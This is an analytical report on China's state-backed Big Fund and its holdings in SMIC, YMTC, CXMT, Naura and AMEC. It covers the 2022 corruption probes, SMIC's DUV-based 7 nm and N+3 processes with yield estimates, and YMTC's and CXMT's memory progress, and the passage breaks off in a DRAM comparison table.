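# SMIC, YMTC, CXMT and China's chip toolmakers as evidence on the Big Fund

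## The Big Fund, the 2022 arrests and three readings of its record

The China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, known as the Big Fund, is a state-backed investor that the Chinese government set up in 2014 to build a domestic chip industry. It buys shares in Chinese chip companies and has raised money three times. Its holdings include SMIC, the country's largest contract chipmaker; YMTC and CXMT, which make memory chips; and Naura and AMEC, which make chipmaking equipment. In the summer of 2022, anti-corruption investigators targeted several people who had run the Fund, along with the former head of a chip group whose companies it had backed. Many observers took the arrests as proof that a state cannot create a chip industry by investing in it. A year later, Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone went on sale with a 7-nanometre-class processor made by SMIC, and by 2026 both memory makers were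 earning large profits. How far those results vindicate the Fund depends partly on what it paid for and partly on technical matters that require defining a few terms.

A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. Node names such as "7 nm" no longer match any one dimension on the chip, though smaller numbers still mean denser circuits. Chipmakers print those circuits with light. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are the older tool, and they can make the finest features only by building one layer in several coarser steps, called multi-patterning. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a shorter wavelength and print finer lines, but their maker is not allowed to ship them to China. Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work, so a low yield makes each working chip more expensive. Export controls are the US and allied rules that limit sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to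 China, including the US Entity List of restricted firms.

### Where the money comes from and how it goes out

The Fund's first phase began in 2014 with 98.7 billion yuan of registered capital and drew mainly on the finance ministry, the China Development Bank and state companies such as China Tobacco. Its first round of investment ended in 2018 and totalled 138.7 billion yuan. TechNode (2023) lists SMIC, YMTC and the phone-chip designer Unisoc among the main recipients. Phase II followed in October 2019 with about 204 billion yuan. Phase III, which Fortune (2024) described as Beijing "doubling down", brought 344 billion yuan (some $47.5 billion) in May 2024, roughly as much as the first two phases combined.

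The Fund takes equity, usually a minority stake, and can sell it later. A Beijing management company, Sino IC Capital, handles the investments of the first two phases, which gave a few people a great deal of discretion. More than 67% of the Fund's money went to foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, according to the South China Morning Post.

Local governments usually invest alongside the Big Fund. Huang's *Chinese Flash Memory Chip Giant YMTC Starts Mainland IPO Preparations* reports that when YMTC raised capital in 2024, Phase II invested together with local state investors and bank-linked funds. The city of Hefei and Anhui province back CXMT, the city of Beijing backs Naura, and Hubei province backs YMTC. This matters for any verdict on the Fund because the state money in these companies comes from several governments with different motives. A city wants a factory and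 jobs within its borders, whereas the Fund has to consider the national industry.

The current stakes in four of the companies come from filings that give the position on 30 June 2026: SMIC's *Announcement of 2026 Interim Results* (2026), CXMT's (长鑫科技) *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026), Naura's (北方华创) *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026) and AMEC's half-year summary (中微公司, 2026). YMTC had not yet listed, and its figures come from its prospectus, as reported in TrendForce's *YMTC Eyes Record RMB 33B STAR Market IPO Fundraising* (2026).

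| Company | Phase I | Phase II | Together | Largest other owner, leaving out nominees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIC | 6.80% | 1.49% | 8.29% | China Information and Communication Technology Group (state), 13.50% |
| YMTC | 11.97% | 1.38% | 13.35% | Hubei Changsheng, 26.54% |
| CXMT (before its July listing) | not in the top ten | 8.73% | 8.73% | Qinghui Jidian, 21.67%, a partnership in which a Hefei state company has 48.90% |
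| Naura | 4.10% | 0.82% | 4.92% | Beijing Sevenstar Huadian (state), 33.15% |
| AMEC | 8.26% | 2.97% | 11.23% | Shanghai Venture Capital (state), 13.64% |

The Fund is not the largest owner of any of the five companies. The gap between its stake and the largest owner's is widest at Naura, where Sevenstar and its parent, Beijing Electronics Holding, together own about 40%. State-owned shareholders of all kinds held 36.29% of CXMT before its listing, according to Baptista's July 2026 Reuters explainer, *What is CXMT and how did it become China's DRAM champion?* Phase II of the Fund therefore held about a quarter of the state's share.

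The Fund's stake on a given date can also understate how much it once invested. CXMT sold new shares equal to about 10% of its enlarged capital, as it announced in 长鑫科技's *首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市招股说明书提示性公告* (2026), which alone cuts Phase II's stake to about 7.9%. Phase I has been selling AMEC shares. Its subsidiary Xunxin owned 12.94% of AMEC in September 2025, as 中微公司's *关于持股5%以上股东权益变动触及1%刻度的提示性公告* (2025) records. By 9 July 2026, sales and dilution had reduced that to 7.98%, according to 中微公司's *关于持股5%以上股东权益变动触及1%刻度的提示性公告* (2026), and the selling plan was not yet complete.

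### The SMNC share swap

SMNC, SMIC's Beijing subsidiary, was founded in 2013 and makes mostly older-generation chips on 12-inch wafers. SMIC owned 51% of it, and the Fund and investment vehicles backed by the Beijing city government owned the rest. Caixin (2025) reported that SMIC would buy the remaining 49% for 40.6 billion yuan, paying with about 547 million new shares at 74.2 yuan each. The price valued SMNC at nearly 82.9 billion yuan, about 98% above its book value. Yicai Global's *SMIC Clears Regulatory Hurdle for China's Biggest Chip Foundry Acquisition* gives SMNC's 2024 profit as 1.7 billion yuan, so the deal valued SMNC at close to fifty times earnings.

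The deal closed in June 2026. It was the largest acquisition ever on Shanghai's Star Market and made the Fund SMIC's third-largest shareholder (Cao, 2026), or second-largest if one excludes a Hong Kong nominee company that only holds shares for other investors. The Fund put no new cash into SMIC. It exchanged roughly a third of a subsidiary for 357 million shares of the parent, worth 26.5 billion yuan at the issue price, which it cannot sell before June 2027. In the same half-year, its Hong Kong arm cut its own SMIC holding by 158 million shares. The Fund ended up with a bigger stake in a listed company and an easier way to sell later, which is sensible portfolio management. Cao took the deal as a sign that Beijing still relies on the Fund to finance the industry's expansion, but a share swap is poor evidence of fresh state support.

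### The investigations of 2022

On 30 July 2022 the Central Commission for Discipline Inspection, the Communist Party's anti-corruption agency, announced that it was investigating Ding Wenwu, the Fund's president. Bloomberg's *China Probes Head of State Chip Fund on Serious Law Violation* quotes the accusation as "serious violation of discipline and law", a stock phrase that usually means corruption. The agency gave no details. By 10 August Caixin's *Five Things to Know About China's Scandal-Struck Chip Industry 'Big Fund'* (2022) counted at least six current and former executives of the Fund and its manager, Sino IC Capital, under investigation. One was Lu Jun, who had headed Sino IC Capital from its start in 2014 until 2020. Qian (2022), in *Three Execs at National IC Fund Manager Are Probed*, named three more from the company, Du Yang, a former director; Yang Zhengfan, deputy head of an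 investment division; and Liu Yang, former head of another division. TechNode (2022) reported that investigators also looked into Wang Wenzhong, a partner at a sub-fund.

The affair badly damaged the Fund's reputation because several of these people had worked where the Fund chose its investments. In 2023 the party expelled Lu over bribery. Zhang Xin, a former inspector at the industry ministry, took over Ding's posts. The authorities published little about what the executives had done, so outsiders cannot say which investments, if any, resulted from the bribes.

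The best-documented case is that of Zhao Weiguo, former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, a chip conglomerate that grew out of Tsinghua University. He never ran the Fund, but he came under investigation in the same crackdown, which Caixin's *China Sentences Former Chip Magnate to Death With Reprieve for Corruption* (2025) describes as centred on the Fund. On 14 May 2025 a court in Jilin province sentenced him to death with a two-year reprieve. If he commits no further crime in that time, he will serve life instead, according to The Standard's *China hands Tsinghua Unigroup former chair suspended death sentence*.

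Qin (2025), in *Former Tsinghua Unigroup Chairman Zhao Weiguo Receives Suspended Death Sentence*, reports the court's findings. Zhao let companies controlled by an associate, Li Luyuan, cheaply buy property that Unigroup should have bought, and so took more than 470 million yuan of state assets. He also handed profitable business to Li and others and overpaid Li's firms for managing construction, which cost the state another 890 million yuan. In a third scheme, a lease at far below the market price cost a listed company 46 million yuan. According to Caixin, the schemes mostly involved a Beijing science park and the construction of a campus to support YMTC.

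The thefts add up to about 1.4 billion yuan, an enormous sum for one man to steal but less than half of one percent of the assets Unigroup reported for 2019. The money came from property and construction rather than chipmaking. The crimes are good evidence of bad oversight, but they do not explain why Unigroup collapsed.

### Two failures and who paid for them

Unigroup failed because of its debts. Its assets rose from 1.3 billion yuan in 2009 to 297.8 billion in 2019, largely through acquisitions. It bought the phone-chip designers Spreadtrum and RDA and merged them into Unisoc. It also bought Linxens, a French component maker, and a majority stake in H3C, which makes network equipment. According to Qin's account, Unigroup used short-term borrowing to fund long-term investments. Lenders accepted this while they believed Tsinghua University backed the company. The university began to withdraw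 in 2018, and from March 2019 Unigroup could no longer issue bonds. It defaulted in November 2020 and entered bankruptcy restructuring in July 2021. A consortium led by two investment firms, Wise Road Capital and JAC Capital, took over the whole group on 11 July 2022, five days before the authorities detained Zhao.

The losses from that collapse fell first on Unigroup's creditors and old owners. The Fund had invested in Unigroup's subsidiaries Unisoc and YMTC, and both survived. Unigroup founded YMTC in 2016 with Phase I of the Fund and investors from Hubei province, and held the majority of its shares. This history makes the episode hard to judge simply, because Unigroup's chairman, now in prison, also helped start China's leading flash-memory company. Today state-backed funds and local development companies own most of YMTC, and it has no controlling shareholder.

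Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor Manufacturing, or HSMC, was a different kind of failure. In 2017 its promoters, who had no record in chipmaking, announced a 128 billion yuan foundry to make 14 nm and then 7 nm chips. They hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former research chief at TSMC, the leading foundry company, based in Taiwan. A private Beijing company owned 90% of HSMC and a state company of Wuhan's Dongxihu district owned 10%. In July 2020 the district government warned of a large funding gap. Work stopped, contractors went unpaid, and in early 2021 HSMC told its staff to leave. It had never produced chips commercially. The Fund had no stake in HSMC. According to the district government, missing land and environmental paperwork had prevented the Fund from investing.

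HSMC was a local government's mistake, so it is evidence about Chinese chip policy more than about the Fund. If anything, the national paperwork worked in that case, though perhaps by accident.

### Three ways to read the record

The harshest interpretation is that state money leads to graft and waste and cannot get China to the technological frontier. In 2022 the South China Morning Post suggested that the affair could prove as big as the Hanxin scandal of 2006, in which China's first home-grown computer chip turned out to be a fake. Bamboo Works' *Zhao Weiguo gets suspended death sentence* presents Zhao's career as the story of China's race to catch up and the many problems that came with it, including hundreds of billions of dollars in state support. The political economist Douglas Fuller offered an explanation in his 2016 book *Paper Tigers, Hidden Dragons*. He argued that firms the state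 favours have little reason to do the slow work of learning because they get money whether or not they improve, while foreign-backed firms in China have to perform.

Unigroup fits this argument very well. It lost access to credit when its patron began to leave, and until then nobody had made it prove that its purchases were paying off. The argument fits the Fund itself less well. The Fund had no part in one of the two failures that critics cite most, and in the other it had backed the subsidiaries that survived. Critics can still reply that executives who take bribes will choose badly even among real companies, and too little is public about the Fund's cases to rule this out.

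Investors who back many risky companies expect most to disappoint and need a few very large winners, and on this view the Big Fund has them. *DRAM龙头过会 多元资本合力托举国产存储* (王, 2026), published in the China Securities Journal the day after CXMT's listing cleared its review, credits the company's turnaround to state, industrial and financial capital working together and to the AI boom that had pushed up memory prices.

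In August 2026 TrendForce put CXMT's market value at close to 4 trillion yuan. At that value, the Fund's stake of a little under 8% would be worth about 300 billion yuan, more than the entire capital of Phase II. This is a paper gain at the height of a memory boom, and the Fund could hardly sell so large a block without driving the price down. But even after a fall of two thirds, the stake would be worth many times the total losses the court found Zhao had caused the state. The valuation doesn't show whether China got the chips it wanted, which was the Fund's purpose.

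A third view, between these two, is that the progress is real but costly and limited. Fortune took roughly this view in 2024, when it called the earlier results mixed and cited notable failures and corruption scandals as well as high-profile successes. Baptista provides more detailed evidence from CXMT, which had about 7.7% of the market for DRAM, the working memory of phones and computers, in 2025. CXMT is the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker, but it trails in high-bandwidth memory, the stacked DRAM that sits beside AI processors, and US export controls keep it from buying some of the best tools. Its advantages are policy backing, state-linked finance and Chinese customers who want a domestic supplier.

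The best argument for this view is that a patient state investor can cover the extra cost of working without EUV for years but can't eliminate it. A factory without EUV can still make finer chips by adding DUV steps, but each step costs money and adds another chance of error. Profits are also an unreliable measure of manufacturing progress. CXMT was still losing money in the first nine months of 2025, according to Caixin's *Memory Chipmaker ChangXin Seeks $4.2 Billion in IPO Amid AI Boom* (2026), and its accounts then improved faster than any factory could. The weakness of this view is that "bounded" is too vague to test unless someone specifies where the bound lies and whether it is moving.

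People on all three sides could accept nearly every fact above. They disagree about how good the chips are and whether the companies could compete with foreign rivals once memory prices fall or the preferential treatment ends. They also disagree about whether the successes came from imported machines, Chinese tools, local governments or the Fund. This last question is the hardest for the Fund's admirers, because in each of the five companies another owner has a larger stake than the Fund.

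## How far SMIC's 7-nanometre chips reach and what they cost

SMIC does not announce its most advanced processes, and Huawei does not say who makes its phone processors. Most of what outsiders know comes from engineers who buy the phones and take the chips apart. TechInsights, which has a laboratory in Ottawa, dominated this business for decades. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, opened a competing laboratory in Oregon and published its first results in June 2026.

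### How a teardown identifies a process

Engineers take the processor off the circuit board, remove the memory that sits on top of it, then photograph and measure the bare piece of silicon, called a die. Its markings and layout usually show who designed it. To identify the manufacturing process, they have to slice thin sections through the die in two directions and image them with an electron microscope. They then measure the pitch, or repeat distance, of the fins (upright ridges of silicon that carry the current), the gates that switch the current, and the lowest metal wires. Each process has its own combination of pitches, so a good set of measurements can identify it. A fuller study, such as TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*, reconstructs every layer and the masks, or stencils, that the factory used to print it.

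A teardown can measure a working chip's geometry, but it can't show how many of the chip's neighbours on the wafer failed or what the wafer cost. In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, the first report from the SemiAnalysis laboratory, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) also say that they measured a few nanometres at a time from a handful of cuts. Their cuts distinguish double from quadruple patterning but do not reveal the wavelength of the light used. The belief that SMIC works without EUV therefore rests mainly on the export ban, with teardowns as supporting evidence.

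Both firms sell these analyses, so each has a reason to find something striking. Ahmad and Wagner's report also advertised the new laboratory and criticised TechInsights for underinvesting. Its headline compares SMIC favourably with Intel on a measure that they later call cherry-picked. The problem with TechInsights is different, in that China put it on an "unreliable entity" list in October 2025, as Particle.news' *TechInsights Ties Huawei's Kirin 9030 to SMIC's N+3 Process* notes. Still, the two rivals have examined the same SMIC process and broadly agree on what it is, which is stronger evidence than either firm's word alone.

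### The Mate 60 Pro and the verdict of September 2023

TechInsights analysed the Mate 60 Pro within about a day. Its Kirin 9000s die measured 107 mm², 2% more than the Kirin 9000, which TSMC had made for Huawei on a 5 nm process before US controls ended that business. The new chip's features were finer than those of SMIC's 14 nm process but coarser than those of a 5 nm process. From the gate, fin and metal pitches, TechInsights concluded that SMIC had made the chip on N+2, its second 7 nm-class process. SemiAnalysis had reported in 2022 that SMIC was already shipping chips made on the first, N+1. N+2 could do more than N+1. According to TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm N+2 in Huawei Mate 60 Pro*, it was the most advanced Chinese process yet found in a product to support everything a phone processor needs, including its built-in memory, without EUV.

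Later that month Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) went much further in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, written for SemiAnalysis, arguing that US export controls were failing. Their main argument was that China could still buy the machines. ASML, the Dutch lithography company, could still ship its NXT:1980i DUV machines there, and TSMC had used the original version of that machine to make more than 100,000 wafers a month of its own 7 nm chips. Other toolmakers were selling SMIC nearly everything they offered, supposedly for 28 nm chips, but most of the same tools also work for 7 nm.

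Patel and his co-authors also rejected a rumour that only 10% of the chips worked, though they conceded that none of their evidence was conclusive. Sources in China put SMIC's defect density at about 0.14 (the usual unit is defects per square centimetre), roughly twice TSMC's. TechInsights' images showed clean, even structures, and phones with the chip varied little in performance.

They estimated that lithography for a 5 nm process would cost 55 to 60% more without EUV. Lithography makes up only about 30% of the cost of processing a wafer, so the wafer would cost some 16 to 18% more, which they rounded to 20%, not counting any loss of yield. They expected SMIC to reach more than 130 million transistors per mm² this way, and Huawei to have a true 5 nm chip in 2025 or 2026.

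That forecast was too optimistic. SMIC's next process did arrive in 2025, but with only 113 million transistors per mm². SemiAnalysis also changed its mind about the controls. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) found that the controls were constraining Chinese chip production, largely because the US had restricted HBM sales in December 2024. The 2023 verdict was about earlier rules, which had let the machines through.

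TechInsights was identifying a chip and SemiAnalysis was assessing American policy. Neither asked whether the Big Fund's managers had chosen well, or whether SMIC would have got as far without the Fund, which now owns about 8% of it. If the export controls had a gap as large as Patel, Ahmad and Xie believed, that would explain much of SMIC's success regardless of who its shareholders were.

### Two years on N+2, and how SMIC prints finer lines

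SMIC stayed on the same 7 nm process, N+2, for two years after the Mate 60 Pro. Sohail, in *Huawei's Pura 70 Ultra Teardown Reveals The Kirin 9010 Is Mass Produced*, reported that process in Huawei's next flagship phone. A Huawei laptop was then rumoured to have a 5 nm chip, but TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) found that it also used N+2. In December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified a third process in the Kirin 9030 processor of Huawei's Mate 80 phones. It is denser than N+2 but much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

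SMIC got there by multi-patterning. In one exposure a DUV machine can print lines roughly 80 nm apart. Double patterning halves that distance:

1. The factory prints temporary ridges 80 nm apart.
2. It coats them with an even film, then etches from above until the film remains only on the two side walls of each ridge.
3. It removes the ridges. Two thin walls now stand where each ridge stood, 40 nm apart, and serve as the stencil for the layer below.

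Quadruple patterning repeats the process, using the thin walls from the first round as the ridges for the second. Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes the Kirin 9030's fins this way, starting with printed lines 128 nm apart and halving the spacing to 64 nm and then 32 nm. Any unevenness in the first film carries through to the final lines, and the wires in the chip's lowest metal layer do alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm in width.

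That layer has a pitch of 32.5 nm, too fine for double patterning. The same layer in Intel's newest laptop chips, made on its 18A process, has a looser pitch of 36 nm, the comparison SemiAnalysis used in its headline. But this lowest layer only connects transistors within a small block. Over a whole design, N+3's transistor density is 38% lower than that of Intel's high-density version of 18A.

### What N+3 achieves

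The fairer comparison is with TSMC's N6, a mature process that uses EUV. Ahmad and Wagner measured N6 in a cheap MediaTek phone chip. Chip designers build logic from small standard cells laid out in rows, so one can compare two processes by multiplying the gate pitch by the height of a cell:

- SMIC N+3: 57 × 228 = 12,996 nm²
- TSMC N6: 57 × 240 = 13,680 nm²

TSMC's N6 needs 5.3% more area than SMIC's N+3 for the same piece of logic, which matches the gap between their published densities of 107.7 million and 113.4 million transistors per mm². The whole difference comes from N+3's cell being 12 nm shorter. SMIC saved height partly by placing the electrical contact directly above the active part of the gate, which N6 does not do. The tradeoff is that N+3 needs more patterning steps than N6, which needs no quadruple patterning in its metal layers.

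SemiAnalysis guesses that a future N+4 would have a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 198 nm. The same calculation then gives 137.8 million transistors per square millimetre, which would match TSMC's N5, the process used to make Huawei's Kirin 9000 in 2020. Ahmad and Wagner consider each step towards N+4 plausible but expect the whole move to be harder than the one from N+2 to N+3.

Density has not brought comparable speed or battery life. Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work than the fastest core in the Kirin 9030 while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5, so it is more than five times as efficient. Apple's M5 performance core is 2.7 times as fast as that Kirin core. SMIC's manufacturing explains only part of the gap, because Apple has better core designs as well as TSMC's newer processes. In 2023, SemiAnalysis ran a cleaner test by comparing the same Arm core in the Kirin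 9000s and in a Qualcomm chip that Samsung had made on a 4 nm-class process. Speed and power were about equal. Samsung was having yield trouble at the time, so the comparison somewhat favours SMIC, but it suggests that a good part of the gap with Apple comes from design.

### Two dies in place of one

In September 2026 Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro, a phone processor that stacks two bonded dies to try to get round the density limit. Each die is about 121 mm², according to IT之家's *华为首款"韬定律逻辑折叠"芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026). Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* describes a teardown by the video channel Geekerwan, which had a laboratory slice the chip open. Most blocks span both dies, with the computing parts on one and their fast memory directly beneath on the other, which shortens the distance signals travel. Both accounts assign the computing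 die to N+3 and the memory die to N+2, but neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

Li (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*, reports Huawei's claim of 55% more transistors per mm² on the same process. The chip stacks two layers, and the claim counts the transistors of both against the footprint of one. By Huawei's figures, density rose from 155 to 238 million per mm², which is 119 million for each mm² of silicon SMIC has to make. Stacking therefore saves space and power but uses more wafer. Huawei reports 41% lower power for the main processor cores at equal performance. The research firm Bernstein estimates that the gap to Apple in phone chips has shrunk from about four years to three, but considers yield and heat unsolved problems in mass production. Huawei has put the chip only in its most expensive phones.

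### Why large dies suffer more

If defects fall at random on a wafer and each one ruins the die it hits, the share of good dies is

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D the number of defects per square centimetre. SMIC does not publish D, so the table uses two assumed values. One is the 0.14 that SemiAnalysis heard in 2023. The other, 0.26, follows from an illustration by the research group Epoch AI, which supposed that 70% of phone dies of 137 mm² work.

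| Die | Area | Yield if D = 0.14 (assumed) | Yield if D = 0.26 (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9000s | 107 mm² | 86% | 76% |
| Kirin 9030 | about 140 mm² | 82% | 69% |
| Ascend 950, each of two logic dies | about 400 mm² | 57% | 35% |
| Ascend 910C, each of two logic dies | about 665 mm² | 39% | 18% |
| Close to the largest printable die | 800 mm² | 33% | 12% |

At the higher defect rate, SMIC would throw away three in ten phone dies but seven in eight of the largest dies. This probably explains why Huawei went from two dies of 665 mm² in its Ascend 910C AI processor to two of 400 mm² in the Ascend 950. It also explains why Huawei is trying stacking on phones first and plans no stacked Ascend before 2030. The formula is crude because it ignores that a designer can switch off a damaged part of a die and sell the rest, and that some dies without defects still fail because they are too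 slow.

Yield can matter more for cost than the extra patterning does. If a SMIC wafer costs 20% more than a rival's EUV wafer and has 0.14 defects per square centimetre against the rival's 0.07, a good 140 mm² phone die costs about 1.3 times as much as the rival's. The factor rises to 1.6 at 400 mm² and 2.1 at 800 mm². Production also takes longer. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to packaged chip, against roughly three for similar work at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

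Reported yields vary and are mostly second-hand. Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable* cites an early 2025 Financial Times report of nearly 40%, with a target of 60%. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC's Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* cites an estimate of 30% for the end of that year. Tom's Hardware reports one usable chip in five for Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips. These figures cover different chips and possibly different definitions of "usable", so they do not show a trend, but all imply that SMIC loses more than half of its large dies. They all concern N+2 or date from its period. TrendForce still ranked N+2 as China's steadiest and best-yielding advanced process after N+3 had appeared.

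### Whether N+3 can make AI chips

In March, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) accepted that N+3 makes a production-quality phone chip but judged it unviable for data-centre AI, because DUV's limits and the newness of the process would mean low yields on large dies. It added that China might carry on anyway for national pride. By May the firm treated the question as more open. *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considered a strategy in which SMIC doubles its wafer capacity and designers join smaller dies by advanced packaging. TechInsights thought smaller dies could bring reasonable yields and commercial viability, and examined whether that would be enough to compete globally.

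The strong form of the March judgement is now out of date. SMIC makes the Ascend 950PR on N+3, and Huawei was aiming for about 750,000 of them in 2026. A standard wafer holds roughly 140 dies of 400 mm², so at a yield of 35%, 750,000 processors with two dies each would need about 2,500 wafers a month, before packaging losses. SemiAnalysis forecast in 2025 that SMIC would have capacity for 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Even if the true figure were half that, the 950PR would take less than a tenth of it. Low yields make these chips expensive but do not stop SMIC from making them in quantity.

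The Financial Times reported that Huawei's Ascend production had become profitable even at a 40% yield. Customers have few alternatives because Nvidia is almost absent from the Chinese market, and the price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR reportedly rose by about 20% in 2026. TechInsights' doubts would matter more in an open market, where buyers could choose chips made by TSMC.

Ahmad and Wagner take a middle position, writing that China is "not closing the gap with Intel, Samsung and TSMC", but that chips good enough for phones, for running AI models and for security-sensitive uses can matter strategically without matching the best. Epoch AI's figures support their claim about the gap. SMIC's N+3 is half as dense as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin processors, and Epoch expects TSMC's processes to stay about twice as dense through 2030. Even *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma 2026),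 an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes the economist Liu Gang as saying that advanced manufacturing is still a key area where China lags.

### Ascend output and SMIC's accounts

Huawei's Ascend sales are a poor guide to what SMIC could make before 2026. By SemiAnalysis's count, Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and was on course to ship 805,000 in 2025. It had also obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from TSMC, in breach of export controls. Particle.news names the intermediary as Sophgo and reports that TechInsights found TSMC-made dies inside the 910C. Most of the 2024 units used one die and most of the 2025 units used two, so the two years together required little more than two million dies. In principle, TSMC could have supplied them all. SMIC did make some, so it and its shareholders deserve credit for only part of the total.

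The 2026 output is better evidence because that stock was running out. Epoch AI's central estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, against 5.9 million AI processors from Nvidia. Nvidia's are so much more powerful that Huawei's total computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. A shortage of HBM holds Huawei back more than any shortage of SMIC dies.

SMIC's profits for the third quarter of 2026 are weak evidence about N+3. *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) reports record revenue of $3.19 billion and a net profit 123.4% higher than a year earlier, with customers in China providing 90.8% of sales. Co-chief executive Zhao Haijun credited the unexpected growth to demand for power-management, specialty memory and controller chips connected with AI, most of which SMIC can make on older processes. The profits also come from a seller's market. Zhao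 said the industry expects a severe shortage of capacity in 2027, lasting until at least the middle of 2028, and until it ends SMIC will not have to win many customers on price.

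## How YMTC and CXMT became competitive in memory chips

The shortage that raised SMIC's profits in 2026 helped China's two memory makers, YMTC and CXMT, far more, and both now earn enormous margins. YMTC makes NAND, the flash storage that keeps data when the power is off, and CXMT makes DRAM. A NAND maker can fit more data on a chip by stacking more layers of memory cells, which depends mainly on depositing films and etching deep holes. A DRAM maker still has to shrink each cell, and the leading companies now use EUV for that. YMTC has therefore matched the best flash chips in the world, while CXMT's most advanced DRAM in TechInsights' comparison is about three generations old.

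### How Xtacking works

A NAND chip needs control circuits to read, write and erase its cells. In the older layout these circuits sit beside the cells and take up area that stores nothing. YMTC's method, Xtacking, moves them to a wafer of their own:

1. On one wafer YMTC deposits a tall stack of alternating films, etches narrow holes through it and lines them with material that holds electric charge. Each point where a hole crosses a layer becomes a memory cell.
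2. On another wafer it makes the control circuits.
3. It polishes both wafers very flat, lines up the copper contacts on their surfaces and joins them face to face. Engineers call this hybrid bonding.
4. It thins the memory wafer from the back, adds the outside connections and cuts the bonded pair into chips.

The chip stores more per square millimetre because the circuits overlap the cells. Some rivals save the same area by building the memory stack on top of the circuits on a single wafer, but those circuits then have to survive the heat of making the stack. YMTC makes its circuits on a separate wafer, away from that heat, so it can use better transistors. *Memory Technology Trends & Outlook*, a TechInsights presentation (Choe, 2025), lists this as a benefit of bonding, and lists alignment, mechanical stress, cleanliness and small voids left by polishing as difficulties. YMTC also has to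 process two wafers to get one wafer's worth of chips.

The Japanese flash maker Kioxia now also sells bonded NAND, which suggests that the method makes commercial sense outside China. According to 华尔街见闻's *全球第三，中国第一！科创板又一巨型IPO获受理* (2026), YMTC holds 5,611 invention patents and agreed in 2025 to exchange patent rights with a leading foreign manufacturer. A rival would have little reason to sign such a deal if YMTC had only copied other companies' work.

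### TechInsights' changing verdict on YMTC

In November 2022 TechInsights found YMTC's 232-layer chip inside a solid-state drive from the camera maker Hikvision. It was the first NAND chip on the market with more than 200 layers, ahead of Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron. TechInsights forecast that YMTC was "poised to be the uncontested global NAND Flash technology leader before 2030" (quoted in Che, *China's top memory chip maker YMTC takes latest step*).

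That forecast assumed that YMTC would keep innovating at the same pace. In late 2022, the US restricted China's access to equipment for advanced NAND and put YMTC on the Entity List, which disrupted the company's expansion (Caixin Global, 2026).

YMTC's next generation, Xtacking 4.0, appeared in 2024 with only 160 layers. TechInsights had to work out the number because YMTC, unusually for the industry, had not published it. TechInsights' *YMTC's Memory Developments Highlight China's Strong Position* tied the reduction to immature Chinese tools, arguing that a simpler and smaller die would help YMTC cope with low yields. TechInsights also found a mark on the die resembling two mountain peaks and linked it to rumours of a project, named after Mount Wudang, to replace foreign equipment. The mark is thin evidence of a move to Chinese tools, and the lower layer count is better evidence, since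 a flash maker gives up storage on every wafer when it removes layers.

TechInsights' *YMTC Xtacking4.0* describes how the 160-layer chip's new arrangement of memory holes did away with the unused "dummy" holes of earlier designs. YMTC also moved the circuits that select a row of cells to the centre of the die, which made reading and writing faster.

Early in 2025 TechInsights found a much taller chip in a drive from YMTC's consumer brand, ZhiTai. heise's *YMTC* gives 294 layers, in two decks of 150 and 144. Some of these layers exist only to improve yield, and TechInsights assumed that about 270 stored data. Choe's presentation that August put the figure at 267. The chip held 20.5 gigabits per mm², which made it the densest flash memory on sale.

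| YMTC chip | Bits per cell | Active layers | Gigabits per mm² | Cells per mm² in each layer (232-layer chip = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xtacking 3.0, four-bit version | 4 | 232 | 19.8 | 100 |
| Xtacking 4.0, found in 2024 | 3 | 160 | 12.66 | 124 |
| Xtacking 4.0, found in 2025 | 3 | 267 | 20.5 | 120 |

The last column divides the density by the number of layers and the bits per cell. By this measure, YMTC packed each layer about a fifth more tightly while it was reducing the number of layers, and kept most of that gain when it added layers again. Its design work evidently continued under the sanctions. The measurements do not show whether YMTC added the layers back with better Chinese tools or with imported ones it already owned.

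YMTC is plainly in the leading group, but it is not clearly ahead of its rivals, so "uncontested" leadership looks like too strong a forecast. Choe's slides also cover a 276-layer Micron chip, whose memory holes are 125 nm apart in one direction, compared with 132 nm in YMTC's chip. SK Hynix planned to sell 321-layer chips by mid-2025. According to China Daily's *Memory chipmaker passes IPO coaching review* (2026), YMTC was mass-producing its 267-layer chips by August 2026 and working on chips with more than 300 layers.

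### CXMT's DRAM generations

A DRAM cell consists of a transistor and a tiny capacitor, which stores one bit as electric charge. The cells sit where two sets of wires cross, the word lines and the bit lines, so multiplying the two pitches gives the area of a cell. For CXMT's G4 process, Choe measured 41.7 and 47.9 nm, which makes 1,997 nm², or about 0.0020 µm². The same presentation covers two earlier CXMT generations and Samsung's D1b:

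| | CXMT G1 | CXMT G3 | CXMT G4 | Samsung D1b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature size | 23.8 nm | 18.0 nm | 16.0 nm | 12.5 nm |
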